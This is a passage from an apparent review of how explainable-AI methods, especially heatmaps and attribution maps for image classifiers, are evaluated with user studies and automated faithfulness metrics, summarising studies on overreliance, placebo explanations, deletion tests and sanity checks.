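A scoping review by Bertrand and colleagues found that people considered interactive explanations more useful and performed better with AI when using them, but took longer. Results on mental effort and overconfidence conflicted. Scoping reviews map findings without pooling them, so this one gives no average size for the improvement. In the admissions tool by Cheng and colleagues, adjustable inputs similarly improved comprehension but took more of people's time.

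In a controlled comparison, Nguyen and colleagues found no significant benefit from making an explanation interactive. They used CHM-Corr, a bird classifier that divides a photograph into 7 × 7 patches and compares them with patches from similar training photographs. In the static version, participants saw the predicted species, five training photographs and the best-matching patches. In the interactive version, they could also choose which patches the model should use and see its new prediction. Eighteen people, mostly machine-learning students, made 1,400 decisions about whether the original prediction was right. About half of the predictions were wrong, so guessing would give an accuracy of about 50%.

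| Original prediction | Correct decisions, static | Correct decisions, interactive |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 85.21% | 86.79% |
| Wrong | 60.13% | 59.39% |
| All | 72.68% | 73.57% |

In a study of 18 people, interactivity didn't help participants catch the model's errors, which is where they most needed help. Because the sample was small and participants' accuracy varied widely, the study could have missed an improvement of a few points, but a large benefit on this task seems unlikely.

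Participants seem to have treated a stable prediction as a correct one. When the model was originally wrong, they recognised the error 65.43% of the time if it switched to the right species after they redirected it, but only 52.55% of the time if it kept its answer. When the model was originally right, their accuracy fell from 90.80% if it kept its answer to 75.21% if it changed. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that redirecting the model made little difference because most of the birds were already clear and centred. Interactivity might be more useful on cluttered images, but this experiment did not test that.

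The results for conversation are more favourable. In *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (2023), people understood, accepted and trusted static explanations more after discussing them with a human expert. Reading the explanations alone did not have this effect. A human expert can notice confusion and adapt, so a chatbot may not help as much.

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) compared a conversational interface with an explanation dashboard. People who used the conversational interface understood the AI system better and trusted it more. But both groups clearly over-relied on the AI, accepting its advice even when it was wrong. The paper suggests that the illusion of explanatory depth may be the cause. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) warns that chatbots' fluent language could strengthen this illusion.

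It is also hard to tell which part of a conversation helps. Mathur and Desai (2026) argue that timing, tone, persona and earlier exchanges affect how well an explanation works. If people do better with a friendly chatbot than with a dashboard, the reason could be the chatbot's manner rather than the chance to ask questions. A fairer test would give both groups the same chatbot and let only one ask follow-up questions.

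## How visual explanations are tested with people

Psychologists, interface designers and visualisation researchers developed most of the methods now used to test heatmaps, originally for other purposes. Different methods suit different questions. An interview may reveal that a radiologist thinks the red patch on an X-ray marks disease, when it only marks what influenced the model. Finding out whether heatmaps lead radiologists to better diagnoses requires an experiment.

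### Methods borrowed from other fields

In a think-aloud session, a participant works on a task and says whatever comes to mind while a researcher listens without helping. Psychologists used the method to study problem-solving, and Clayton Lewis brought it to interface design at IBM in 1982. Ericsson and Simon argued in 1980 that people can report what they are attending to at the moment, but often reconstruct their reasons afterwards. The method works well for early designs, because a handful of people may be enough to expose a confusing colour scale.

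Participants in a Wizard-of-Oz study use what looks like a working program while a hidden person produces its responses. John Kelley named the method in the early 1980s while developing a calendar program that accepted typed English. A team could use the method to try out a chatbot that answers questions about heatmaps before writing the software. The hidden person may understand questions that real software would not, so the results can be too favourable. Scripting the responses in advance avoids this problem. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) used a simulated AI that judged photographs of food and made its errors at the same six positions in a series of 24 questions for every participant.

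A usability test gives people typical tasks, such as finding the region that mattered most to the model, and records whether they finish, how long they take and where they get stuck. Software companies adopted such tests widely in the 1980s. Participants often fill in a standard questionnaire afterwards, such as the ten-item System Usability Scale or NASA-TLX, which measures workload. An explanation can do well on these measures even if it is not faithful to the model.

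Interviewers usually prepare questions but follow up on unexpected answers. Cappuccio and colleagues found that interviews were particularly common in studies with specialists such as doctors. Interviews are better for learning what an explanation lacks than for learning what people do. For example, doctors who say they would check every heatmap may not do so on a busy shift.

In visualisation research, a test that asks which bar is tallest rewards charts that answer that question and misses unexpected discoveries. In 2005 Saraiya, North and Duca proposed insight-based evaluation to capture these discoveries. They let people explore gene data freely with one of five tools while thinking aloud, recorded each insight and when it came, and had an expert score its value. This approach could also count what people discover about an X-ray model, such as its reliance on a side marker. Someone would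 have to check each discovery against the model, because a false belief about it can sound as insightful as a true one.

Long-term case studies follow a few experts for weeks or months as they use a tool for their own work. Shneiderman and Plaisant set out this approach for visualisation in 2006, combining observation, interviews and automatic logs. Such a study could show whether radiologists still open an AI tool's heatmaps once the novelty has worn off, but without a comparison group it can't show that the heatmaps improved their diagnoses.

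A controlled experiment can isolate the effect of a visual explanation. It compares versions of a system that differ in one respect, such as whether a heatmap appears, and assigns people to them at random. If doctors chose their own version, the most experienced might all choose the heatmap, and the effect of their experience would look like a benefit of the heatmap.

### One film and 21 explanations

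An early experiment on explanation displays tested ways of explaining film recommendations. The website MovieLens used the ratings of people with similar tastes to predict how much a user would like a film. In *Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations* (2000), Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl showed 21 displays to 78 MovieLens users and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how likely they would be to see the film after viewing each one.

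A simple bar chart that grouped the neighbours' ratings into good, neutral and bad scored highest. A sentence about how often MovieLens had been right for that user in the past did almost as well. A more detailed graph, which also showed how similar each neighbour was to the user, scored lower than displays with no explanation.

The experiment compared many designs under the same conditions, which few studies since have done on this scale. But its question measured how persuasive the designs were. Participants did not watch the film, so a design that made every film seem attractive would have scored highest, even if the films were bad.

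In 2005, Bilgic and Mooney tested explanations of book recommendations. Participants rated a book after seeing only the explanation, then rated it again after learning more about the book. A good explanation should keep the two ratings close. A chart of neighbours' ratings led people to overestimate the books, while an explanation based on keywords from the book's description produced closer ratings. A heatmap can have the same fault if it makes a diagnosis more convincing without helping anyone judge it.

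### Three levels of evaluation

By 2017, many papers called a model interpretable without saying how to check. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) described the prevailing standard as "you'll know it when you see it" and proposed three levels of evaluation.

In *application-grounded evaluation*, the intended users do the real task or a shortened version of it. For example, doctors might diagnose patients with and without the explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim also recommend comparing the explanation with one a human expert wrote for the same purpose. Such studies give the most direct evidence but are hard to arrange. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023), an article on AIhub, describes a test with working fraud analysts, who had to take time away from their regular jobs. None of the three explanation methods,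 which included LIME and SHAP, improved the analysts' decisions.

*Human-grounded evaluation* uses simpler tasks that members of the public can do, such as choosing the better of two explanations or predicting the model's output. These studies are cheaper and make it easier to vary one thing at a time, such as how long people have to look.

*Functionally-grounded evaluation* uses a formal measure, such as the number of features in an explanation, instead of human participants. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the type of model or explanation.

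The simpler levels are useful only if their results carry over to real work. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested investigating this with a large table of measured performance, with a row for each real task and a column for each explanation method. The table might show that tasks from different fields have similar needs. For example, preventing a medical error at the bedside and spotting an abusive post on social media both require a quick decision about one case. They acknowledged that filling the table would be expensive, because every cell requires a study in a real application.

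### Predicting what the model will do

The best-known human-grounded task is forward simulation, in which people use an explanation to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. The idea is older than XAI as a field. *Transparent Queries* (Muramatsu and Pratt, 2001) studied what people knew about the changes that search engines made to their queries without telling them, such as dropping common words. Asking people to predict and explain search results can reveal what they don't know about these changes. For example, someone who expected the query "to be or not to be" to find *Hamlet* would be wrong if the engine ignored all six words.

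*Explained anomaly detection in text reviews* (2023) used forward simulation to test explanations of a model that flags unusual product reviews. The test had four steps:

1. Participants studied 20 reviews with the model's predictions but no explanations.
2. They predicted the model's output for 10 new reviews.
3. They studied other examples with explanations.
4. They predicted the output for the same 10 reviews again.

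The effect of the explanations is the accuracy in step 4 minus the accuracy in step 2. If someone improves from 6 correct predictions out of 10 to 8, the effect is 20 percentage points. In this study, the explanations generally did not help. Even a positive result would have been ambiguous, because participants had also had more practice by step 4. A control group that studied the extra examples without explanations would separate the effect of the explanations from that of practice.

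Other designs have a training round with feedback. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) describes one in which participants answered 15 questions and learned after every five which answers were right. They then answered another 15 without feedback. Each of the four versions had 20 participants.

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tried to prevent two problems with forward simulation. An explanation may reveal the model's output, as when a heatmap carries the caption "evidence for pneumonia". Participants may also ignore the model and simply give the true answer. If the true answer is obvious and the model is right 90% of the time, they can predict 90% of its outputs this way without understanding the model. Hase and Bansal used equal numbers of cases the model got right and wrong, which reduces this strategy's success to 50%. *Does Explanation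 Correctness Matter?* (2026) prevented the strategy by using a task in which neither prior knowledge nor visual intuition helped.

People can also correctly predict an AI's output for the wrong reason. *Micro-entries* (2020) recommends asking them how confident they are and why they expect that output, and repeating the questions as they learn.

For image models, critics consider forward simulation unrealistically hard. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, reviewed 97 papers with user studies and listed several alternatives. The examples in this table apply them to the X-ray model:

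| Task | What the participant does |
|---|---|
| Forward simulation | Predicts whether the model will report pneumonia |
| Relative simulation | Picks the scan that will get the highest pneumonia score |
| Counterfactual simulation | Changes a scan so that the model no longer reports pneumonia |
| Feature importance query | Says whether the model uses the side marker |
| Marginal effects query | Says whether a larger cloudy patch would raise the score |
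| Failure prediction | Predicts the output for scans the model gets wrong |

The choice of task can change the conclusion. Rong and colleagues cite a study in which asking participants to change the input revealed differences between explanations that had not shown up in forward simulation, where participants predict the model's output.

All six tasks are AI-focused, meaning that participants answer questions about the model. In an image-focused task, they answer questions about the image, such as whether the patient has pneumonia, and can use the model's help. An engineer looking for faults in the model needs to do well on AI-focused tasks, but a doctor mostly needs the right diagnosis and could reach it without being able to predict the model's behavior.

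### What to compare a heatmap with

Suppose that doctors diagnose 70% of scans correctly on their own, 78% when they see the AI's answer and 82% when they also see a heatmap. A study that compared only doctors working alone with doctors who saw both the answer and the heatmap would report a benefit of 12 points, but 8 of those points come from the AI's answer alone.

A placebo explanation helps to interpret the remaining four points. It looks like an explanation but carries no information about the prediction, as with a random heatmap. If doctors also reach 82% with random heatmaps, the content of the real heatmaps made no difference. In that case, perhaps any coloured overlay makes people look at the scan for longer.

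| Comparison | What a difference shows |
|---|---|
| No AI and AI's answer alone | The effect of the advice |
| AI's answer alone and answer with heatmap | The effect of adding a heatmap |
| Placebo heatmap and real heatmap | The effect of the information in the heatmap |

A 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues suggests why placebo explanations, which give no real information, might work. A researcher asked people at a photocopier to let her go first to copy five pages. About 60% agreed when she gave no reason and 93% when her only reason was "because I have to make copies", almost as many as with a real reason. The empty reason didn't help when she asked to copy 20 pages, so people may examine reasons more carefully when more is at stake. Eiband and colleagues tested the idea in a nutrition app in 2019 and found that empty explanations produced about as much trust as real ones.

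A good placebo heatmap looks real but doesn't help participants read the scan. Coloured noise spread over the whole scan may look so odd that participants dismiss it. A heatmap taken from another scan looks realistic, but it can highlight the right place by accident because lungs are always in roughly the same position. If real heatmaps then do no better than the placebo, that may be because the placebo was partly informative.

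Many studies compare explanation methods only with one another. Rong and colleagues warn that such a comparison always produces a winner, even if none of the methods is better than showing no explanation.

### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

Suppose an AI recommends one of two answers in each of 100 cases and is right in 80. People make the final decision. Because there are only two answers, anyone who rejects a wrong recommendation gives the right one. The invented results below compare people who see only the recommendation with people who also see a heatmap.

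| | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations accepted | 70 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 8 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 12 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Final answers correct | 70 + 12 = 82 | 76 + 6 = 82 |
| Overreliance | 40% | 70% |

Overreliance here is the share of wrong recommendations that people accept. The heatmaps made people more willing to accept any recommendation, right or wrong. People accepted six correct recommendations that they would otherwise have rejected, but also six wrong ones that they would otherwise have corrected. Accuracy was therefore 82% both with and without the heatmaps, and someone who looked only at accuracy would conclude that they made no difference.

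The balance depends on how good the AI is. If p is the share of recommendations that are correct, a the share of correct ones that people accept and o the overreliance, then

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − o)

If the same people used a weaker AI that was right 60% of the time (p = 0.6) and accepted its advice at the same rates, they would be right 76.5% of the time without heatmaps and 69% with them. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the heatmaps would raise accuracy by almost four points. Researchers can therefore infer little about one AI from an experiment with another unless a and o are reported separately. Errors also differ in how much harm they do, and a missed tumour is usually worse than an unnecessary second scan.

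People who accept wrong advice from an AI might have made the same mistake alone. Researchers can check this by asking people for an answer before showing them the AI's recommendation, then recording who switches. But answering first can change how people behave. Buçinca and colleagues cite a study in which people made the most accurate final decisions when they had to commit to a preliminary answer first.

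### Who takes part, and in which condition

Many studies recruit members of the public through websites that pay for short online tasks. This makes large samples affordable, but most participants have no training in specialist tasks such as reading X-rays. Specialists are scarce, so studies that recruit them are often small. Rong and colleagues mention studies with 14 medical professionals and with five radiologists.

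Slightly more than 55% of the studies that Rong and colleagues reviewed used a between-subjects design, in which each person sees only one version. The largest of these had 1,250 people in five conditions. About 30% of the studies used a within-subjects design, in which everyone sees every version, and the remaining 15% or so combined the two.

A within-subjects experiment needs fewer participants because it compares people with themselves, which removes much of the variation between individuals. Suppose participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points and a heatmap raises average accuracy by 3 points. A between-subjects experiment needs about 350 people to have an 80% chance of detecting this effect at the usual significance level. A within-subjects experiment needs about 55 if people's scores with and without the heatmap have a correlation of 0.7.

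When the same people test several versions of a system, earlier versions influence how they respond to later ones. A doctor who has learned from a heatmap that the model relies on the side marker will still know this when the heatmap is removed. Researchers vary the order so that practice does not always favour the same version, but this does not undo what people have learned. The order of cases also matters. Rong and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who saw the system's weaknesses first used its explanations less than people who saw its strengths first.

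### Ratings, behaviour and what researchers count

Researchers can measure trust by asking people whether they trust the AI or by recording how often they follow its advice. The two methods often give different results. Rong and colleagues found studies in which people said they trusted a model but did not follow its suggestions. Rong and colleagues also distinguish subjective understanding, which people report themselves, from objective understanding, which researchers measure with tasks such as forward simulation, where people predict the model's output. In their review, explanations usually raised subjective understanding but had mixed effects on objective understanding.

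They recommend collecting both kinds of measure and not relying on a single question such as "Do you trust the explanation?" But testing more measures makes a false positive more likely. If an explanation has no effect and researchers test ten independent measures at the 5% level, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Researchers guard against this by preregistering the study, which means publishing their hypotheses, measures and sample size before collecting data. They then cannot present a chance finding as what they set out to test.

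In practice, trust is the most popular measure. Cappuccio and colleagues recorded the following among papers on explanation interfaces:

| Type of study | Count | What it measured | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled experiment | 53 | Trust | 33 |
| Interview | 28 | Understandability | 30 |
| User observation | 18 | Usability | 24 |
| Usability study | 15 | Satisfaction | 20 |
| Survey | 10 | Task performance | 14 |
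| Wizard of Oz | 2 | Transparency | 8 |

The two halves of the table are separate counts, so the rows do not show which type of study measured what. The numbers are approximate, since a list elsewhere in the same review names only 28 papers for trust. Still, the gap between trust and task performance is large. Insight-based evaluation and long-term case studies do not appear as categories.

Rong and colleagues' review found a more balanced mix of measures. Of its 97 papers, 31 measured trust, 25 objective understanding, 22 subjective understanding and 20 how well people performed with the AI. The papers came from leading conferences on AI and human-computer interaction, which may favour experiments with objective measures.

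Tests in real applications are rare in both traditions. *An Overview of Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (XAI)* (2024) classed only 7% of the studies it reviewed as driven by a particular field of application. Another 69% tested new ideas for explanations, mostly in fictional or simplified scenarios, and 24% studied evaluation methods.

### When an easier test gives a different answer

Buçinca and colleagues tested whether a simplified task and user ratings can substitute for measuring performance on a real decision. Their simulated AI judged whether the fat content of a plate of food was above a certain percentage, and was right 75% of the time. Its explanations were either photographs of four similar plates or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. Each person who saw explanations saw both types.

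In one online experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted the AI's decision. In another, 102 people judged the food themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with explanations, 19 saw the recommendation alone and 18 had no AI.

| | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI** | | |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Share of people who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
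| **Judging the food** | | |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Share of people who preferred it | 37% | 63% |

Preferences reversed between the two tasks. People who judged the food preferred the ingredient list and trusted it more, although they were worse at catching the AI's errors with it. Their overreliance was 52% with the list and 37% with the photographs. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the explanations, as in the invented example.

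Buçinca and colleagues think mental effort explains the reversal. Predicting the AI's answer forces people to study the explanation, and participants found the ingredient list more demanding. When they only had to judge the food, they could skip that effort and accept the recommendation. This is plausible, but the experiments did not measure how closely people read the explanations.

Although the prediction task was misleading in some respects, its preference ratings would have led a designer to choose the photographs, which were better for catching errors. The ratings from the realistic task would have led to the worse choice. Besides using different tasks, the two experiments revealed different information, the true fat content in the first and the AI's answer in the second. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results, so the reversal was probably not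 chance. But because they tested only one topic and two kinds of explanation, the results show only that proxy tasks sometimes mislead.

People in the control conditions were right 46% of the time without AI and 68% with its recommendations alone, compared with 74% for people who also saw explanations. Even with explanations, people did no better than the AI alone, which was right 75% of the time. The six-point benefit of explanations is less certain than its reported significance suggests, because the analysis appears to have treated 2,016 answers as independent although they came from 84 people. Only 19 of those people were in the group without explanations.

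Finally, 11 people judged the food in person while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the photographs. Most people had also preferred them in the prediction task, but not in the online version of this task. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking made the participants think harder about the explanations. If so, thinking aloud, a standard method for observing behaviour, changed the behaviour being observed. These participants were also mostly graduate students rather than online workers, and 11 people are too few to tell which difference mattered.

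## Tests without participants, and whether they predict human results

Automated tests are much cheaper than user studies because they can score thousands of heatmaps without recruiting anyone. Without a correct map for comparison, each test must measure some other property that a good map should have. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, warn that these tests, like the attribution methods they evaluate, are often based on intuition.

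### Deletion and insertion

Deletion is a common test of faithfulness. A program removes the highest-scoring pixels in a map, then the next highest, and so on, and runs the classifier after each step. If the map is faithful, the probability of the class should fall quickly.

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a 0.9 probability of "boxer", and two maps rank its pixels differently:

| Share of pixels removed | None | One third | Two thirds | All |
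|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, map A's order | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Probability, map B's order | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The score is the area under each curve. For each third of the pixels, we average the probabilities before and after the removal, then take the mean of the three results:

Map A: (0.75 + 0.45 + 0.20) / 3 ≈ 0.47

Map B: (0.85 + 0.60 + 0.25) / 3 ≈ 0.57

Lower is better, so map A does better. Real tests use smaller steps, often 5% or 10% of the image. They also need to be compared with removing pixels in random order, because 0.47 would be a poor result if random removal gave 0.45. Deletion tests only the order of the map's scores, so a map that gave the dog's head a thousand times the score of the grass would do no better than one that gave it twice the score.

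Insertion instead starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, so a larger area under the probability curve is better. A related measure, monotonicity, checks whether the scores correlate with the class probability as pixels are restored.

### Images unlike the training data

As with occlusion, the probability in a deletion test may fall only because the altered image looks unusual. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) measured how much this matters for a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant.

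They removed patches in four ways. Three of them filled the patch with a value: one darker than anything in the test scans, one brighter than anything in them, or the scan's own minimum. The fourth, attention masking, makes the transformer ignore the patch altogether. The table gives some of the deletion scores, where lower is better:

| Order of removal | Very dark | Very bright | Scan's minimum | Attention masking |
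|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

Grad-CAM did hardly better than a random order with very dark patches, but far better with attention masking. A researcher who tried only the dark patches would have concluded that none of these methods was faithful. Poolpol and colleagues stress that the ranking of the methods changed with the type of removal, but the top two were so close that their order could be due to chance.

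The problem may be less severe for ordinary photographs. Elisha and colleagues normally blacked out pixels, but found the same trends when they used blur or random noise instead. The difference could be because black is a normal value in a photograph, whereas the dark value in the MRI study lay outside the range of the test scans.

Attention masking works only for transformers. For other networks, Hooker and colleagues removed the pixels that each attribution method scored highest, then retrained the model on the altered images so that it would be familiar with the gaps. Several methods then did about as well as random rankings. But retraining produces a new model, which may learn to use evidence that the original ignored.

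A comparison can also be unfair if some maps explain a specific class and others do not. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over all three classes, its score with attention masking worsened from 0.336 to 0.475. Much of Grad-CAM's lead over attention-based maps therefore came from explaining a specific class.

### Robustness, complexity and overlap

A robustness test changes the input slightly and measures how much the map changes. Researchers usually count a small change in the map as good, but a program that drew the same oval on every photograph would get a perfect score. Also, if changing the input changes how the model reaches its answer, a faithful map should change too.

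Complexity tests favour maps that concentrate on a few places. One measure is entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the map's total score that falls on part i. If four regions share the score equally, the entropy is 1.39. If one region has 70% and the others 10% each, it is 0.94. The second map is easier to take in, but it would misrepresent a model that used all four regions equally.

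Overlap tests compare the map with a region that a person has marked, such as a box around a dog. The energy-based pointing game measures the share of the map's total score that falls inside the box. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) points out that such a box shows where the object is, not what the model used. For example, a faithful map for the wolf classifier that relied on snow would highlight the background and so do poorly on an overlap test.

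Fresz and colleagues reduce this problem with mosaics. They put four photographs in a two-by-two grid, two of them from the class being explained, and measure

precision = positive score on the two target photographs / positive score on the whole mosaic

A map that spread its score evenly would get 0.5. The test still assumes that the evidence for a class lies in the photographs of that class, but the result no longer depends on whether the model uses the dog or the grass behind it.

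They also propose testing the metrics themselves, with a method from psychology. A metric is used to rank the attribution methods separately for each image, and Krippendorff's alpha measures how well these rankings agree. Alpha is 1 if the rankings are identical and close to 0 if they are random. If alpha is low, the method with the best average result may be a poor choice for a new image.

### Chest X-rays and radiologists

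*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known medical test of overlap. It tested seven attribution methods, including Grad-CAM, on several neural networks and ten conditions, and compared how well the heatmaps and radiologists located each condition. The heatmaps did worse than the radiologists, as Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* reported. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind on small abnormalities and those with complex shapes, and did better when the model was more confident.

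Part of the gap was to be expected, because a coarse Grad-CAM grid cannot follow the outline of a small lesion. The result is a good reason not to use these maps to locate disease, but it is ambiguous evidence about whether they faithfully show what the model used. A map can miss the lesion because the attribution method failed or because the model was relying on something else, and the link with confidence is consistent with either explanation.

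The later breast MRI study illustrates that ambiguity. In an example of a malignant tumour, the class-specific maps all highlighted the lesion, yet the methods' deletion scores differed widely. A radiologist who judged the maps by whether they marked the tumour would have had no reason to prefer one over another. Poolpol and colleagues conclude that clinical plausibility cannot show whether an explanation is good. Their evidence comes from one model, which classified only 57% of the test scans correctly, so the ranking of methods may not hold for more accurate models.

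### Randomising the model

An explanation of a model should change if someone replaces the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues turned this idea into two tests.

One test checks whether a map depends on the model's weights. It replaces the weights of a trained network with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working down, and compares the new map with the original at each stage. For Inception v3, a large image classifier, this took 17 stages. A second test checks whether a map depends on what the model learned. It shuffles the training labels and trains a network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network has learned nothing useful about, say, handwritten digits, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

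Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation's map by Grad-CAM's. The maps from both failing methods barely changed even when every weight was random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using any model.

With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomisation, but the signs of the scores were scrambled almost at once. Someone looking at a map without signs could mistake an explanation of a randomised network for one of a trained network. The outline survives because the method multiplies by the pixel values. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, confirmed this effect, but found that conclusions about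 images did not carry over directly to text.

These results led to several objections. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, blame the choice of task. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so even a random network may respond mainly to the digit, and its map should then look like the trained network's. They designed tasks in which the correct maps for the two networks would differ. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for the random one. Their evidence consists of example maps, but it shows that the method's output sometimes depends on the model.

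Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the test to rank methods. They prove that pure noise gets an excellent score, because two unrelated noisy maps are as dissimilar as the test could ask for. This gives an advantage to plain gradients, which are noisy. They also argue that some similarity is correct. A partly randomised network has the form

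f(x) = g(φ(x))

where φ stands for the untouched lower layers and g for the randomised upper ones. If φ does not respond to a patch of grass, no choice of g can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map should leave the grass blank both before and after.

In their own occlusion test, which replaced patches with blurred copies, guided backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients, so the two kinds of test rank the methods in opposite ways. But the argument about lower layers does not justify relying on a map that stays the same when all the weights are random. The randomisation test is safest when used as a warning. A map that never changes cannot help anyone debug the model, but a map that changes more is not necessarily better.

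Other researchers modified the explanations. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) compares each pixel's scores across the labels and sets the irrelevant ones to zero. With this change, gradient times input passes the test. However, passing is weak evidence that an explanation is good, because noise also passes.

### Impossibility theorems

An attribution that follows its definition exactly may still not answer the user's question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved this for methods with two properties, completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the scores add up to the change in the model's output from the baseline. Linearity means that if a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

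SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. A model with one feature shows why they can mislead. Take a baseline of 0, an input of 1 and two models:

A(x) = x

B(x) = 3x up to x = 0.5, and 2 − x after that

Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness requires a score of 1 for both. But raising x slightly above 1 increases the output of A and decreases the output of B. The user wants to know the effect of such a small change, but the score only describes the total change from the baseline.

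The theorem generalises this example under two assumptions. The baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, as an all-black image usually does. The family of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with a simple bend elsewhere, which ordinary neural networks can do. Suppose a user looks only at the scores and decides whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output. Let a be the chance of a correct answer when the output rises and b the chance when it falls, each for the least favourable model. Then

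a + b ≤ 1

Flipping a coin scores exactly 1. The same limit applies to deciding whether the model responds to a feature at all, such as a watermark on an X-ray. Most participants in the house-price experiments drew the kind of conclusion this theorem rules out.

A worst case need not be typical, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, where the models may have been simpler. No method did well on images, but those experiments tested single pixels, and people who read heatmaps usually ask about regions.

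The theorem shows that users need further assumptions before they can treat the scores it covers as a guide to changing the input. It does not show that Shapley values are a wrong way to divide up a prediction, and it does not cover LIME, Grad-CAM or plain gradients. The proposed alternative is to change the input and run the model again. For a watermark of ten pixels on a model whose output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect a small effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. That is a lot of computing for one question, but a method designed for a particular model could need far less.

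*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that it is unsurprising for a simple list of scores to fail on a highly complex model. It proves that attributions also fail on some very simple functions if one group of features is correlated, and proposes scoring groups of features instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related result for rankings. When features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete. In its experiments, two features with equal effects swapped places nearly half the time, and switching to another version of SHAP did not help.

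### Three kinds of map, 166 people and seven metrics

Kares and colleagues tested whether automated scores predict what people learn from a map. They recruited information and communication technology graduates online and analysed data from 166 of them. Each person saw maps from only one method: Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME. The maps explained ResNet-50's predictions for 12 object classes.

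For each class, participants studied three photographs with their maps and estimated what percentage of such images the classifier would get right. They then predicted whether it would be right about each of six more images. At the end, they rated their trust and their satisfaction with the explanations.

Neither trust nor satisfaction differed significantly between the groups. Average satisfaction was between 3.8 and 4.0 out of 5 for all three methods. The other results were as follows, with the best value in each row in bold:

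| Measure | Better if | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | | | | |
| Error in estimated accuracy (points) | Lower | **18.1** | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions | Lower | **37%** | 39% | 40% |
| **Metrics** | | | | |
| Deletion | Lower | 0.127 | **0.069** | 0.128 |
| Insertion | Higher | **0.901** | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Monotonicity | Higher | 0.734 | **0.830** | 0.486 |
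| Entropy | Lower | 10.49 | **9.30** | 10.11 |
| Sparseness | Lower | **0.428** | 0.808 | 0.556 |
| Change after a small disturbance | Lower | 0.910 | 1.673 | **0.901** |
| Overlap with the object | Higher | 0.39 | **0.44** | 0.41 |

People estimated the classifier's accuracy best with Grad-CAM, while guided backpropagation scored best on four of the seven metrics. Before collecting data, Kares and colleagues had predicted that guided backpropagation would also do best with people. Grad-CAM's advantage was modest, and its lead over guided backpropagation in predicting individual images was not significant. The experiment had no group without maps, so it cannot show whether any of the maps helped.

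The way the maps were displayed may explain some of Grad-CAM's success. Its colours lay over a clearly visible photograph, while LIME's photograph was faint and guided backpropagation had no photograph behind it. All participants could see the original image above the map, but only the Grad-CAM group could match colours to objects without looking back and forth. The metrics are calculated from the raw scores, so the display doesn't affect them.

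### Why several metrics pointed the wrong way

Kares and colleagues then examined whether people made better estimates for classes whose maps had better metric scores. They tested each metric separately in each group. Of the 21 tests, 12 were significant, and in 7 of those a better score went with worse estimates.

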